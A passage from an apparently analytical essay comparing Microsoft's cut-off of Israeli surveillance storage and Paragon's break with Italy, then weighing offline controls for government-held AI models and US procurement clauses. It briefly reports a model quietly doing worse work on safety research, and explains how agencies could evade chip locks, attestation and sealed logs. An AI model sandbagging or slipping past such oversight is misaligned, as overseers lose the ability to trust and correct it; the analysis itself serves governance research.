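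The Israeli military could get around the ban by moving the surveillance work to one of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and Microsoft would not tell the Associated Press how it would prevent this. Hossam Nasr, an organiser of the employee protests whom Microsoft had fired, called the decision "unprecedented" but noted that it affected only a small set of services for one unit.

#### Where the recordings went

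The Guardian's article gave the unit warning. The unit held up to 8,000 terabytes of data in the Netherlands and hastily moved it after the article appeared, according to Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*, which relayed the Guardian's reporting. The newspaper's sources thought the data might be going to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented.

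Fifty days passed between the article and Microsoft's announcement. To copy 8,000 terabytes in that time, the unit would have needed an average speed of about 15 gigabits per second, which is manageable for a large customer connecting two data centres. A shut-off without notice on 6 August would have been far more damaging.

Israeli officials said they had backed everything up and that the cut-off did "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. They had good reason to say this even if it was untrue, and a later court case casts some doubt on it. US prosecutors have charged Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a man from Gaza, with taking part in the attacks of 7 October 2023. Their evidence includes six recordings of calls from that day, which Israel's domestic security service, the Shin Bet, gave to the FBI.

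According to The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK*, a Shin Bet representative told the FBI that Israeli authorities had been unable to access the original recordings since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked the cloud services that held them. The defence asked the court to halt authentication of the copies. No ruling had been reported as of mid-October 2026.

The filing suggests that the backup was incomplete or did not serve every agency that used the data, but it does not establish that anyone lost or deleted the originals. A copy good enough for a spy agency's intelligence work may be useless in court if nobody can compare it with the original.

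We can't tell from this whether Israel stopped collecting the calls. Microsoft could end its own part in the programme, and probably made the programme more expensive for a while, but the unit's antennas, staff and most of its data stayed under Israeli control.

#### The customer's next contract

Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft's Israeli sales office, left in May 2026 after an investigation into the office's work with the defence ministry, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. Several managers responsible for governance left too. Microsoft's final report in June does not mention the departures.

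In that report, Microsoft says it is revising the checks it makes before signing national security contracts and has opened an anonymous channel for employees who suspect misuse. It is also reviewing how it handles security clearances in some countries outside the United States. Microsoft does not explain what went wrong with clearances, but at any company in this position, a secret customer's government may forbid cleared employees who know what the customer is doing from telling their own head office.

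Israel's defence units have reportedly moved much of their cloud computing to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple products such as office software. The Jerusalem Post reported in May that the ministry's contract with Microsoft comes up for renewal at the end of 2026 and that both sides want to continue on a smaller scale.

Amazon and Google won Nimbus, Israel's main government cloud contract, in 2021. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink* reports that leaked documents show the contract specifically prohibits them from cutting Israel off as Microsoft did, even if their policies change. Israeli officials had foreseen that employees, shareholders or European lawsuits might push the companies to leave.

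Berger warned after the cut-off that security agencies might learn to avoid private vendors, especially foreign ones. Israel instead has two foreign vendors, Amazon and Google, that gave up much of their legal freedom to leave. They could presumably still stop the servers they run, but that would breach their contracts. Microsoft could point to a breach by its customer when it cut off service.

### Paragon and Italy

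Paragon sells Graphite, spyware that lets a government read messages on a target's phone. On 31 January 2025 WhatsApp disclosed that it had notified roughly 90 people, including journalists and activists, that they had been targeted with Paragon's spyware. Several were Italian, including Francesco Cancellato, editor of the news site Fanpage, which had run an undercover investigation into the youth wing of the prime minister's party. Luca Casarini and Beppe Caccia, who helped found the migrant rescue charity Mediterranea Saving Humans, were also targeted.

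Paragon says it sells only to selected democracies, and its terms forbid illicit targeting of journalists and civil society. WhatsApp detected the attacks in the Italian cases, and the people it warned went public. As far as the public record shows, Paragon did not discover these cases through its own monitoring.

#### Who ended the contracts

The two sides' accounts are hard to reconcile. In early February, the Guardian, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that Paragon had suspended Italy when the allegations emerged and terminated the contract within days, after concluding that Italy had broken its terms. In mid-February, the Italian government told parliament that the contract was still in force.

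COPASIR, the parliamentary committee that oversees Italy's intelligence services, published its findings in June. It said the agencies had suspended and then ended their contracts with Paragon after the outcry in the press. Paragon replied a few days later that it had ended the contracts itself. It said it had offered the government and parliament a way to determine whether anyone had used Graphite against Cancellato, and had ended the contracts because the Italian authorities declined the offer.

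Italy's intelligence coordination department, the DIS, did not deny turning Paragon down. It said such a check by the company would have exposed secret activities to a private foreign firm and damaged the Italian services' standing with their foreign counterparts.

Paragon's reasons also shifted. In February its reported reason was a breach, but by June it was stressing that Italy had not let it find out whether one had occurred. Both could be true if Paragon considers a refusal to cooperate a breach in itself. A more cynical reading is that each side wanted to be seen as the one that ended the relationship, Paragon to reassure its other customers and Italy to avoid looking like a client dropped by a spyware company.

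#### What COPASIR could check

Graphite logs each use by an operator. COPASIR found that these logs were on servers the customer controlled, that Paragon could not read them, and that the customer could not delete entries. Similarly, the monitor on Claude Gov records risk scores that Anthropic can't see. Both products record evidence of how the customer uses them, and the customer decides who can see it.

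COPASIR's members are lawmakers with a legal right to oversee the secret services, so Italy could let the committee check what it would not let Paragon check. The committee reached different conclusions about the activists and the journalist:

- Italy's services had used Graphite against Casarini and Caccia. COPASIR considered this lawful, because the government had authorised it and the agencies were interested in their possible links to irregular immigration, not in their human rights work.
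- The committee found no evidence that the Italian intelligence services had used Graphite against Cancellato.

The finding about the activists raises the same problem as the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause, which is that a vendor can object to a use that is legal. The Italian government treated two founders of a rescue charity as suspects, and a properly signed authorisation made the surveillance legal, but to Paragon they look like the civil society figures its terms are meant to protect. Better logs would not settle the disagreement, because both sides could read the same entry and still disagree about whether it showed misuse.

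A second check might have answered some of the questions left open by the finding about Cancellato. A week after COPASIR published its report, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, announced that it had found forensic traces of Graphite on the iPhone of Ciro Pellegrino, another Fanpage journalist, and on the phone of a prominent European journalist who wished to remain anonymous. It linked both cases to a single Paragon customer, which it did not identify.

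COPASIR could not learn from the Italian intelligence services' records what a foreign agency had done with its own copy of Graphite. Paragon might have been able to compare information from several customers, if it held any. Italy's refusal protected its secrets but made it harder for Italy to clear itself.

### Why installed spyware still needs its maker

Italy depended more on Paragon than the Pentagon did on Anthropic, even though Italy had Graphite's logs and operator accounts on its own servers. Spyware is much less useful without its maker, because it has to get onto phones whose manufacturers are trying to keep it out.

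To infect a phone, Graphite needs an exploit, which takes advantage of a flaw in the phone's software or in an app. Once Apple or WhatsApp fixes the flaw, the exploit stops working on updated phones. WhatsApp disrupted the campaign against 90 of its users in December 2024, and in February 2025 Apple fixed the flaw that Citizen Lab connected with the attacks on the two journalists. After such fixes, a customer could still own a working copy of Graphite but be unable to infect new phones with it. Finding another suitable flaw takes rare skill or a great deal of money, and customers pay companies like Paragon to do it for them.

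A vendor can cut off a customer without sending a command, by no longer supplying new exploits and waiting for phone companies to patch the flaws that the old ones use. Suppose, for illustration, that an exploit has an even chance of surviving each three-month period. Once the vendor stops supplying new ones, the customer's last exploit has a 25% chance of still working after six months and a 6% chance after a year. If the customer has two independent exploits, the chance that at least one still works is 44% after six months and 12% after a year.

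Spyware also needs servers that pass data from infected phones to the agency without revealing who is behind them. Researchers try to identify these servers, as Citizen Lab did with some of Paragon's, and someone must replace any that are exposed. A maker that runs part of this network can withdraw that part immediately. It is less clear how much of Graphite's network Paragon ran for Italy, or whether it could disable an installed copy remotely.

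Another Israeli spyware maker, NSO Group, evidently has more direct control. In a lawsuit brought by WhatsApp, NSO acknowledged disconnecting ten government customers in recent years over abuse. WhatsApp's lawyers cited testimony in the case to argue that a customer does little more than enter a target's phone number, and that NSO's system does the rest. An agency that relies on such a product is closer to renting a service than to owning a tool, even if it keeps hardware on its own premises.

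### Comparing the two cut-offs

| | Microsoft in Israel | Paragon in Italy |
|---|---|---|
| How the vendor learned of the misuse | From the Guardian, after its own review had found no breach | Apparently from WhatsApp's disclosure and the people who had received warnings |
| What it could verify | How much storage the customer used, where, and with which services, but not what the files contained | Nothing in the logs without Italy's permission |
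| What it could switch off | Any subscription on its own servers, at once | New exploits, support and any servers it ran itself |
| How soon the agency could replace it | Within weeks for most of the data, by Israeli officials' account | Not publicly known |

In both cases outsiders made the discovery, using information that neither vendor had. WhatsApp could see attacks arriving on its users' accounts, and the Guardian had people willing to talk. Microsoft was better placed only after it had been told what to look for, because it could then compare the accusation with records that the customer did not control.

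Paragon reportedly responded to this weakness by making continued service depend on an inspection. If an agency needs a vendor's help every few months, the vendor can ask to see the logs and leave if the agency refuses, even if the vendor can't prove anything. Italy chose to lose Graphite rather than accept an inspection. It has a sizeable spyware industry of its own to turn to, and a government with fewer alternatives might have decided differently.

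Israel's experience shows the value of having a second supplier ready. The Azure services that Microsoft disabled stopped working immediately, unlike the Pentagon's copy of Claude, but the unit had spent seven weeks preparing and mainly needed to move files. Replacing a storage provider is also simpler than replacing a model, because recordings don't change when they are moved to Amazon's disks, while a different model gives different answers.

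### Where the comparison with AI models breaks down

An AI model that a vendor hosts is much like Unit 8200's storage, in that the agency's time to prepare for a cutoff depends on how much warning it gets from the vendor or the press. Models on classified networks resemble Paragon's product in that the customer has them on its own machines and relies on the maker for new versions, but the cause of that reliance is different.

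Once Paragon cuts off a customer, Graphite stops working because Apple, WhatsApp and others keep changing the software on the phones it attacks. Nobody is trying to stop an installed copy of Claude from summarising field reports. The Pentagon went on using Claude for seven months after the break with Anthropic. Over the same period, an agency with a cut-off spyware product would have been able to reach fewer and fewer phones.

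A vendor that withholds the next version of a model therefore has less leverage than a spyware maker. If it followed Paragon's example and demanded to see the logs before delivering an update, the agency could refuse and go without the update.

Misuse of a model is also harder for outsiders to detect. The spyware had been on Pellegrino's phone, which Citizen Lab could examine. If an analyst uses a model to search location data that the government has bought, nothing reaches the phones of the people the data covers, so WhatsApp and Apple have no attack to detect.

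## Proposals for controls that work without a connection

An installed AI model, unlike spyware, keeps working after its maker withdraws support, so anyone who wants control over an air-gapped copy has to arrange it before delivery. Researchers have published several ways to do this. They designed many of the hardware locks to counter chip smuggling or dangerous training runs, where an offender needs thousands of chips, while an agency misusing a model might need only the eight or so chips in one server.

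| Control | What an outsider could do | What it requires of the hardware | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring licence | Revoke, by not renewing | The agency can't disable the lock inside its own chips | Designs on paper |
| Encrypted weights with attestation | See which software runs, and withhold the key if it is the wrong software | The agency can't read the chips' protected memory | On sale for cloud use; unproven against a state that has the machines |
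| Two-party start-up | Refuse to let the model start | The same, and the machines must restart from time to time | Proposed |
| Sealed logs | See past use | Every request passes through the logger | Research systems |
| Protected reporting | See what vendor staff on the site see | Nothing special, though the agency controls the doors | Cleared staff exist; a specific right to report is an idea |

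None of these would let an outsider install a new version of the model. The agency would still decide that.

### Licences that run out

In offline licensing, a chip needs a licence to keep running at full speed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes each licence as a cryptographic key that acts as a temporary password for a set amount of computation. After that, the chip shuts down or slows until its operator obtains another licence. Counting operations has an advantage over counting days, because an agency could set back a clock.

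Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each chip. Each block would control a simple job that the chip can't do without, such as routing data. On a sealed network, a renewal would go like this:

1. Every block generates a random number that it has never used before.
2. Someone copies the numbers to a drive and takes it to whoever issues licences.
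3. The issuer signs a licence for each number with a private key.
4. A courier brings the licences back, and each block checks its signature against a public key built into the chip.
5. The block adds to its allowance, which then falls with every operation. At zero, the block stops doing its job.

Petrie suggests carrying drives by hand only as a fallback when a network fails, but a sealed site would have to do it every time. With 10,000 blocks per chip, an eight-chip server would send only about 1.3 megabytes of random numbers and receive about 5 megabytes of signatures. The blocks would take up just 0.5% or so of an NVIDIA H100 chip.

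The issuer could revoke access by declining to sign, but would learn nothing about what the agency asked the model. The lock applies to the chip, whatever it is running, so an agency with a readable copy of the weights could move them to older chips that have no lock.

Nobody has built Petrie's design. An earlier design, proposed in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), would add a simpler lock to existing chips through a firmware update, possibly within a year if the chips have certain common security features. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such mechanisms, cites an assessment that describes remote enforcement through hardware as "highly speculative" and "unproven".

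A state would also be a harder opponent than the one Petrie mainly had in mind, a secret project with a billion dollars trying to unlock more than 10,000 chips. Petrie treats a government with physical access as the more ambitious case. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks on a chip without damaging it, which is daunting across a large fleet, but a national laboratory might need to do so on only eight chips.

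The length of the licence is another problem. The Pentagon took about 210 days to replace Claude in the last of its systems. If Anthropic could have refused to renew a 30-day licence, those systems could have gone at least 180 days without a model. A licence with 210 days left would have avoided the gap, but a forbidden programme could also have kept using the model for those 210 days.

### Weights that open only on approved machines

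A vendor could deliver the weights encrypted and release the key only to a machine that proves what software it is running. This proof is called attestation, and the connected version of Gemini already relies on it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how attestation works on current chips. The processor measures the software loaded at start-up and signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer, and the GPU produces its own signed report. If both reports are valid, the machine can process prompts and weights in memory that its own administrators can't read.

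This protection slows models only slightly. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the slowdown below 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion.

A sealed site could do the check by courier too. The courier would carry the report to the vendor, who would compare it with an approved configuration and send back a key that only that machine could decrypt. *Amulet* (2025) describes a research design that needs only one attestation, to allow for customers' devices that may not always be online. After the attestation, the protected part of the device scrambles the weights so that an ordinary GPU can compute with them without revealing the originals.

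Attestation lets the vendor check a machine's configuration without seeing the prompts. The approved configuration can include the safety stack, so an agency that removed a filter would fail its next check and get no key. But after one successful check, the vendor has no further control over the machine unless the machine loses the key at shutdown or the vendor adds an expiring licence. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes a related restriction that would tie licensed weights to a single device.

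These proposals all depend on the chips protecting secrets from the people who control the site. *CloakLM* (2026) says that someone who can probe the hardware or bypass its firmware may be able to read the weights directly from a GPU's memory, even with confidential computing switched on. It proposes scattering the weights around the memory so that a stolen copy is hard to reassemble. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says commercial attestation still falls substantially short of a version that could resist a state with physical access, though the gap is narrowing.

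The state might not need to open the chip. The chain of trust ends at a manufacturer such as Intel or NVIDIA, and the US government has legal power over both. It might try to make one of them vouch for a machine that the vendor would have rejected.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) discusses FlexHEG, a proposal for stronger enclosures that would surround AI chips with a tamper-proof case and a separate "guarantee processor". Some designs would erase the chip's secrets or permanently blow its fuses if they detected an intrusion. A military buyer would want to know how often false alarms would trigger this.

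### Two keys to start

A vendor could split the key between the agency and an outsider, so that the model starts only when both cooperate. To split a key *K*, the vendor picks a random string *A* of the same length and computes *B* = *K* ⊕ *A*, where ⊕ compares the strings bit by bit and writes 1 wherever they differ and 0 elsewhere. The agency gets *A* and the outsider gets *B*. Neither half alone reveals anything about *K*, but *A* ⊕ *B* restores it.

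The outsider can then block the model from starting each time, but cannot stop it once it is running, so a server that never restarted would never need the outsider's half of the key again. The halves also have to be combined inside protected memory. Otherwise the agency could copy the complete key and start the model without the outsider.

More holders can make the system both safer and more reliable. Suppose that each holder is reachable 95% of the time, that each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, and that these events are independent:

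| Rule | Chance that enough holders are reachable | Chance that a thief gets enough keys |
|---|---|---|
| One holder decides | 95% | 1% |
| Both of two must agree | 90% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three must agree | 99% | 0.03% |

The last rule looks best on these numbers, but if the agency, the vendor and an inspector each hold a key, the agency and a compliant inspector can start the model over the vendor's objection.

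Petrie recommends such a quorum for signing chip licences. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no prototype of a related idea, requiring several parties to approve a training run. Its open questions include how to choose the signatories and what to do when one of them doesn't answer. The second question is awkward for a military system, because the system must treat silence as either approval or refusal.

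### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

A sealed log would give an inspector general or a legislative committee a reliable record of how the agency used the model, but no power to stop that use. The usual method is a hash chain. A hash function *H* turns any text into a short code that changes completely if the text changes. For each new record *r*ᵢ, the logger computes *h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ∥ *r*ᵢ), where ∥ means joining end to end. Each code depends on every record before it, so an official who edits last month's entry changes every later code.

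The agency could still recompute the whole chain after an edit, so someone outside the agency has to keep an earlier code for comparison. *Mandato* (2026), a design for AI agents' logs, calls for periodic timestamped checkpoints that let an auditor verify the record without trusting the operator. On a secret network, a checkpoint could be 64 characters on a card that a committee keeps in its safe, and it would reveal nothing readable about the prompts. If the committee collects one every Friday, an official has at most a week to alter an entry unnoticed.

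An agency could give inspectors a single entry and show that it belongs to the sealed log without disclosing the rest. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which the proof for a log of 80 million events took up only 3 kilobytes.

A chained log cannot prove that every event was recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes and evaluates a working logging system, explicitly excludes such proof from its aims, and its recorder protects only the events that reach it. An agency could run a forbidden search on a second copy of the model that has no logger attached.

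Attestation can close part of that gap. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes that the machine sign a statement of which model and prompt it loaded and what answer it gave, then write the statement to an append-only log. If a vendor's weights could be unlocked only on machines running the approved logger, using that model without logging it would require breaking the hardware's security. The agency could still use another company's model, including an open-weight one.

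Italy already had a simpler version of sealed logs for the spyware Graphite. Italian agencies couldn't delete entries from the logs, and the parliamentary committee read them. So of the five controls, sealed logs are the easiest to imagine in a real secret service.

### Cleared staff with a right to report

Vendor employees inside the agency could notice things that a licence or an attestation report can't show, such as which office asked for a tool and why. OpenAI already has staff with security clearances on its classified service. A contract could give such staff a right to report what they notice to a named outside recipient, give them access to the logs, and forbid the agency to punish a report by withdrawing clearances.

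US law offers a partial basis in the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, which lets employees of intelligence contractors take an "urgent concern" to Congress through an inspector general. The term covers serious abuses and violations of law. It may not cover lawful programmes that break a vendor's usage policy, the kind Anthropic and the Pentagon argued about.

This control needs no new hardware, but the agency issues the passes and assigns the work. The agency can therefore keep vendor staff away from a sensitive programme without punishing anyone. Emil Michael treated an Anthropic executive's question about one operation as evidence of hostility, and an employee who depends on the Pentagon for a clearance would be in a weaker position than that executive.

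### Who should hold the switch

*Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes signed licences with a budget and an expiry date, and places governing authority in the key that signs them. Petrie leaves open who should hold that key.

#### The case against the vendor

An off switch can stop the model when the agency most needs it. In Petrie's design, the allowance returns to zero whenever a chip loses power. The agency can't store spare licences, because each one is issued for a random number that the chip has just generated. A power cut at an air-gapped headquarters would therefore stop the model until a courier had travelled to the issuer and returned with a new licence. The agency could keep an emergency key on site, but it could also use that key to continue a forbidden programme. The outsider would have, at most, a record that someone had used the key.

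The key would also attract attackers. A thief who copied it could issue unlimited licences, and Petrie warns that destroying every copy would disable the chips permanently. A wartime enemy would find destroying the key more useful than copying it, and might find a company's offices easier to enter than a military base. Backups in several places and separate keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage, though each backup adds another place where the key could be stolen.

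Such controls also raise a question of legitimacy. Michael, quoted by Toh and Mullins, objected to putting military rules "in the hands of one private company". Some of the Pentagon's critics share this worry. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that companies were gaining power over decisions in warfare that are ultimately the state's responsibility, including those about guardrails on a state's military use.

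Switching off a product goes further than declining further business, which a vendor can argue any supplier may do. A customer refused the next version still has the current one, whereas a switch takes away something already in use. The vendor can also reply that it would be switching off only its own product, but if replacement takes seven months, a veto over that product can amount to a veto over the operations that rely on it.

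#### The case for the vendor

Supporters of vendor control can argue that agencies face few other checks. The officials who review a secret programme often work for the people who ordered it, and outsiders have no device, such as a phone, to examine for traces of what the programme did. The Intercept has also reported that the Pentagon cut its civilian-protection staff and brought in AI assessments.

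That is a good reason to give the switch to someone outside the agency, but not to the company, which would be asked to cut off a customer worth hundreds of millions of dollars and might also use the switch in a dispute over price.

The vendor's knowledge of the model is a better argument for a switch. OpenAI discovered that GPT-6 Astra was quietly doing worse work on safety research, which a customer might never have noticed. But a vendor can warn an agency about a fault without a switch, by letter if necessary, and the agency has its own reasons to act on the warning. The argument supports a switch only where the fault suits the agency, for example if a model labels people as combatants too readily.

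#### Courts, legislators and inspectors

A third position is that an outside public body should have the power to switch the model off. This answers the complaint about unelected companies holding that power, and the vendor could still advise as an expert. Toh and Mullins argue that democratic control of military AI begins with the government rebuilding its own expertise, even if this causes some inefficiency. A public body would need that expertise to use an off switch, though Toh and Mullins don't propose one.

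Judges could approve renewals much as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves surveillance, in secret and with clearances. Courts are independent, though a judge who usually hears only the government's side may approve nearly everything. Lawyers cleared to argue against the agency would help but would add more delay.

Legislators can inspect records that an agency would never show a company, as Italy's committee did. But they may belong to the governing party or lack the information to ask good questions. Senator Warren, for example, was still requesting the text of the Pentagon's AI contracts in July 2026.

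Inspectors general have staff with security clearances and work close to the systems, so they could read the logs every week. But a president can remove inspectors general. Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. A legislature could protect them better against removal, or have them send their findings to a committee automatically.

These weaknesses are a reason to divide the powers among different bodies. An inspector is well placed to read the logs. Deciding whether to stop a model during an operation requires weighing the law and the harm a stoppage would do, which is closer to a court's ordinary work. In wartime, however, any of these bodies, including a court, can be as hard to reach as a vendor.

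### Purchasing terms that pull the other way

US procurement rules have been giving agencies more power. On 6 March 2026, a week after the ban on Anthropic, the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, published a draft clause for AI contracts. The clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would require vendors to grant an "irrevocable" licence to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". The licence would last only as long as the contract, so a vendor could still decline to renew.

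Other terms in the March draft went further than the licence:

- The system could not refuse a request because of the vendor's discretionary policies. GSA added that this didn't require retraining the model or altering its weights, so trained refusals could presumably stay while policy filters could not.
- Vendor staff could look at government data only where strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to incidents, and the government could see a record of each look. Checking for breaches of a usage policy would not obviously qualify.
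- Where the clause conflicted with the vendor's own terms, the clause would prevail.

Kramarczyk and Robbins's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* reports that companies criticised the draft's broad scope, its ban on foreign AI components and its unlimited licence. GSA issued a second draft on 17 June. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) reports that the second draft kept the word "irrevocable" but limited the licence to the purposes and scope of work in each contract or order. Venable's list of the government's rights under the new licence does not include the March ban on refusals, so GSA may have dropped it. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the new draft also stated that vendors need not disclose their model weights. This leaves room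 for vendors to deliver the weights encrypted.

GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a "class deviation", a policy that applies before formal rulemaking, and it took effect on 19 October. Officials may also add it to existing contracts. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) lists many changes from the draft but none to the licence, so the word "irrevocable" may have survived. The clause still overrides conflicting vendor terms, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). GSA has not given dates for the formal rulemaking, which will include another round of public comment.

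The final text strengthens the agency's own power to suspend a model. Under the June text, the government could suspend a model until the vendor had fixed its performance problems, and now it can do so "at any time".

It also protects what GSA calls "government usage context", meaning records that are created by the government's use of the model and reveal how the government works or what it is doing. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar who had suggested a similar test, told Will (2026, *‘Hallelujah’*) that the definition helps clarify the line between guarding sensitive information and undermining the product. A weekly count of high risk scores from one intelligence office could easily be protected under this definition, even with every prompt removed.

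GSA's clause governs purchases made through its contracts, while the Pentagon negotiated its classified deals separately. Under an irrevocable licence, a vendor that refused a monthly renewal halfway through a contract would probably be in breach. A technical licence that expired on the contract's last day would be easier to defend. Congress could still pass a statute giving a court or an inspector the power of renewal, and a purchasing clause could not override that statute.
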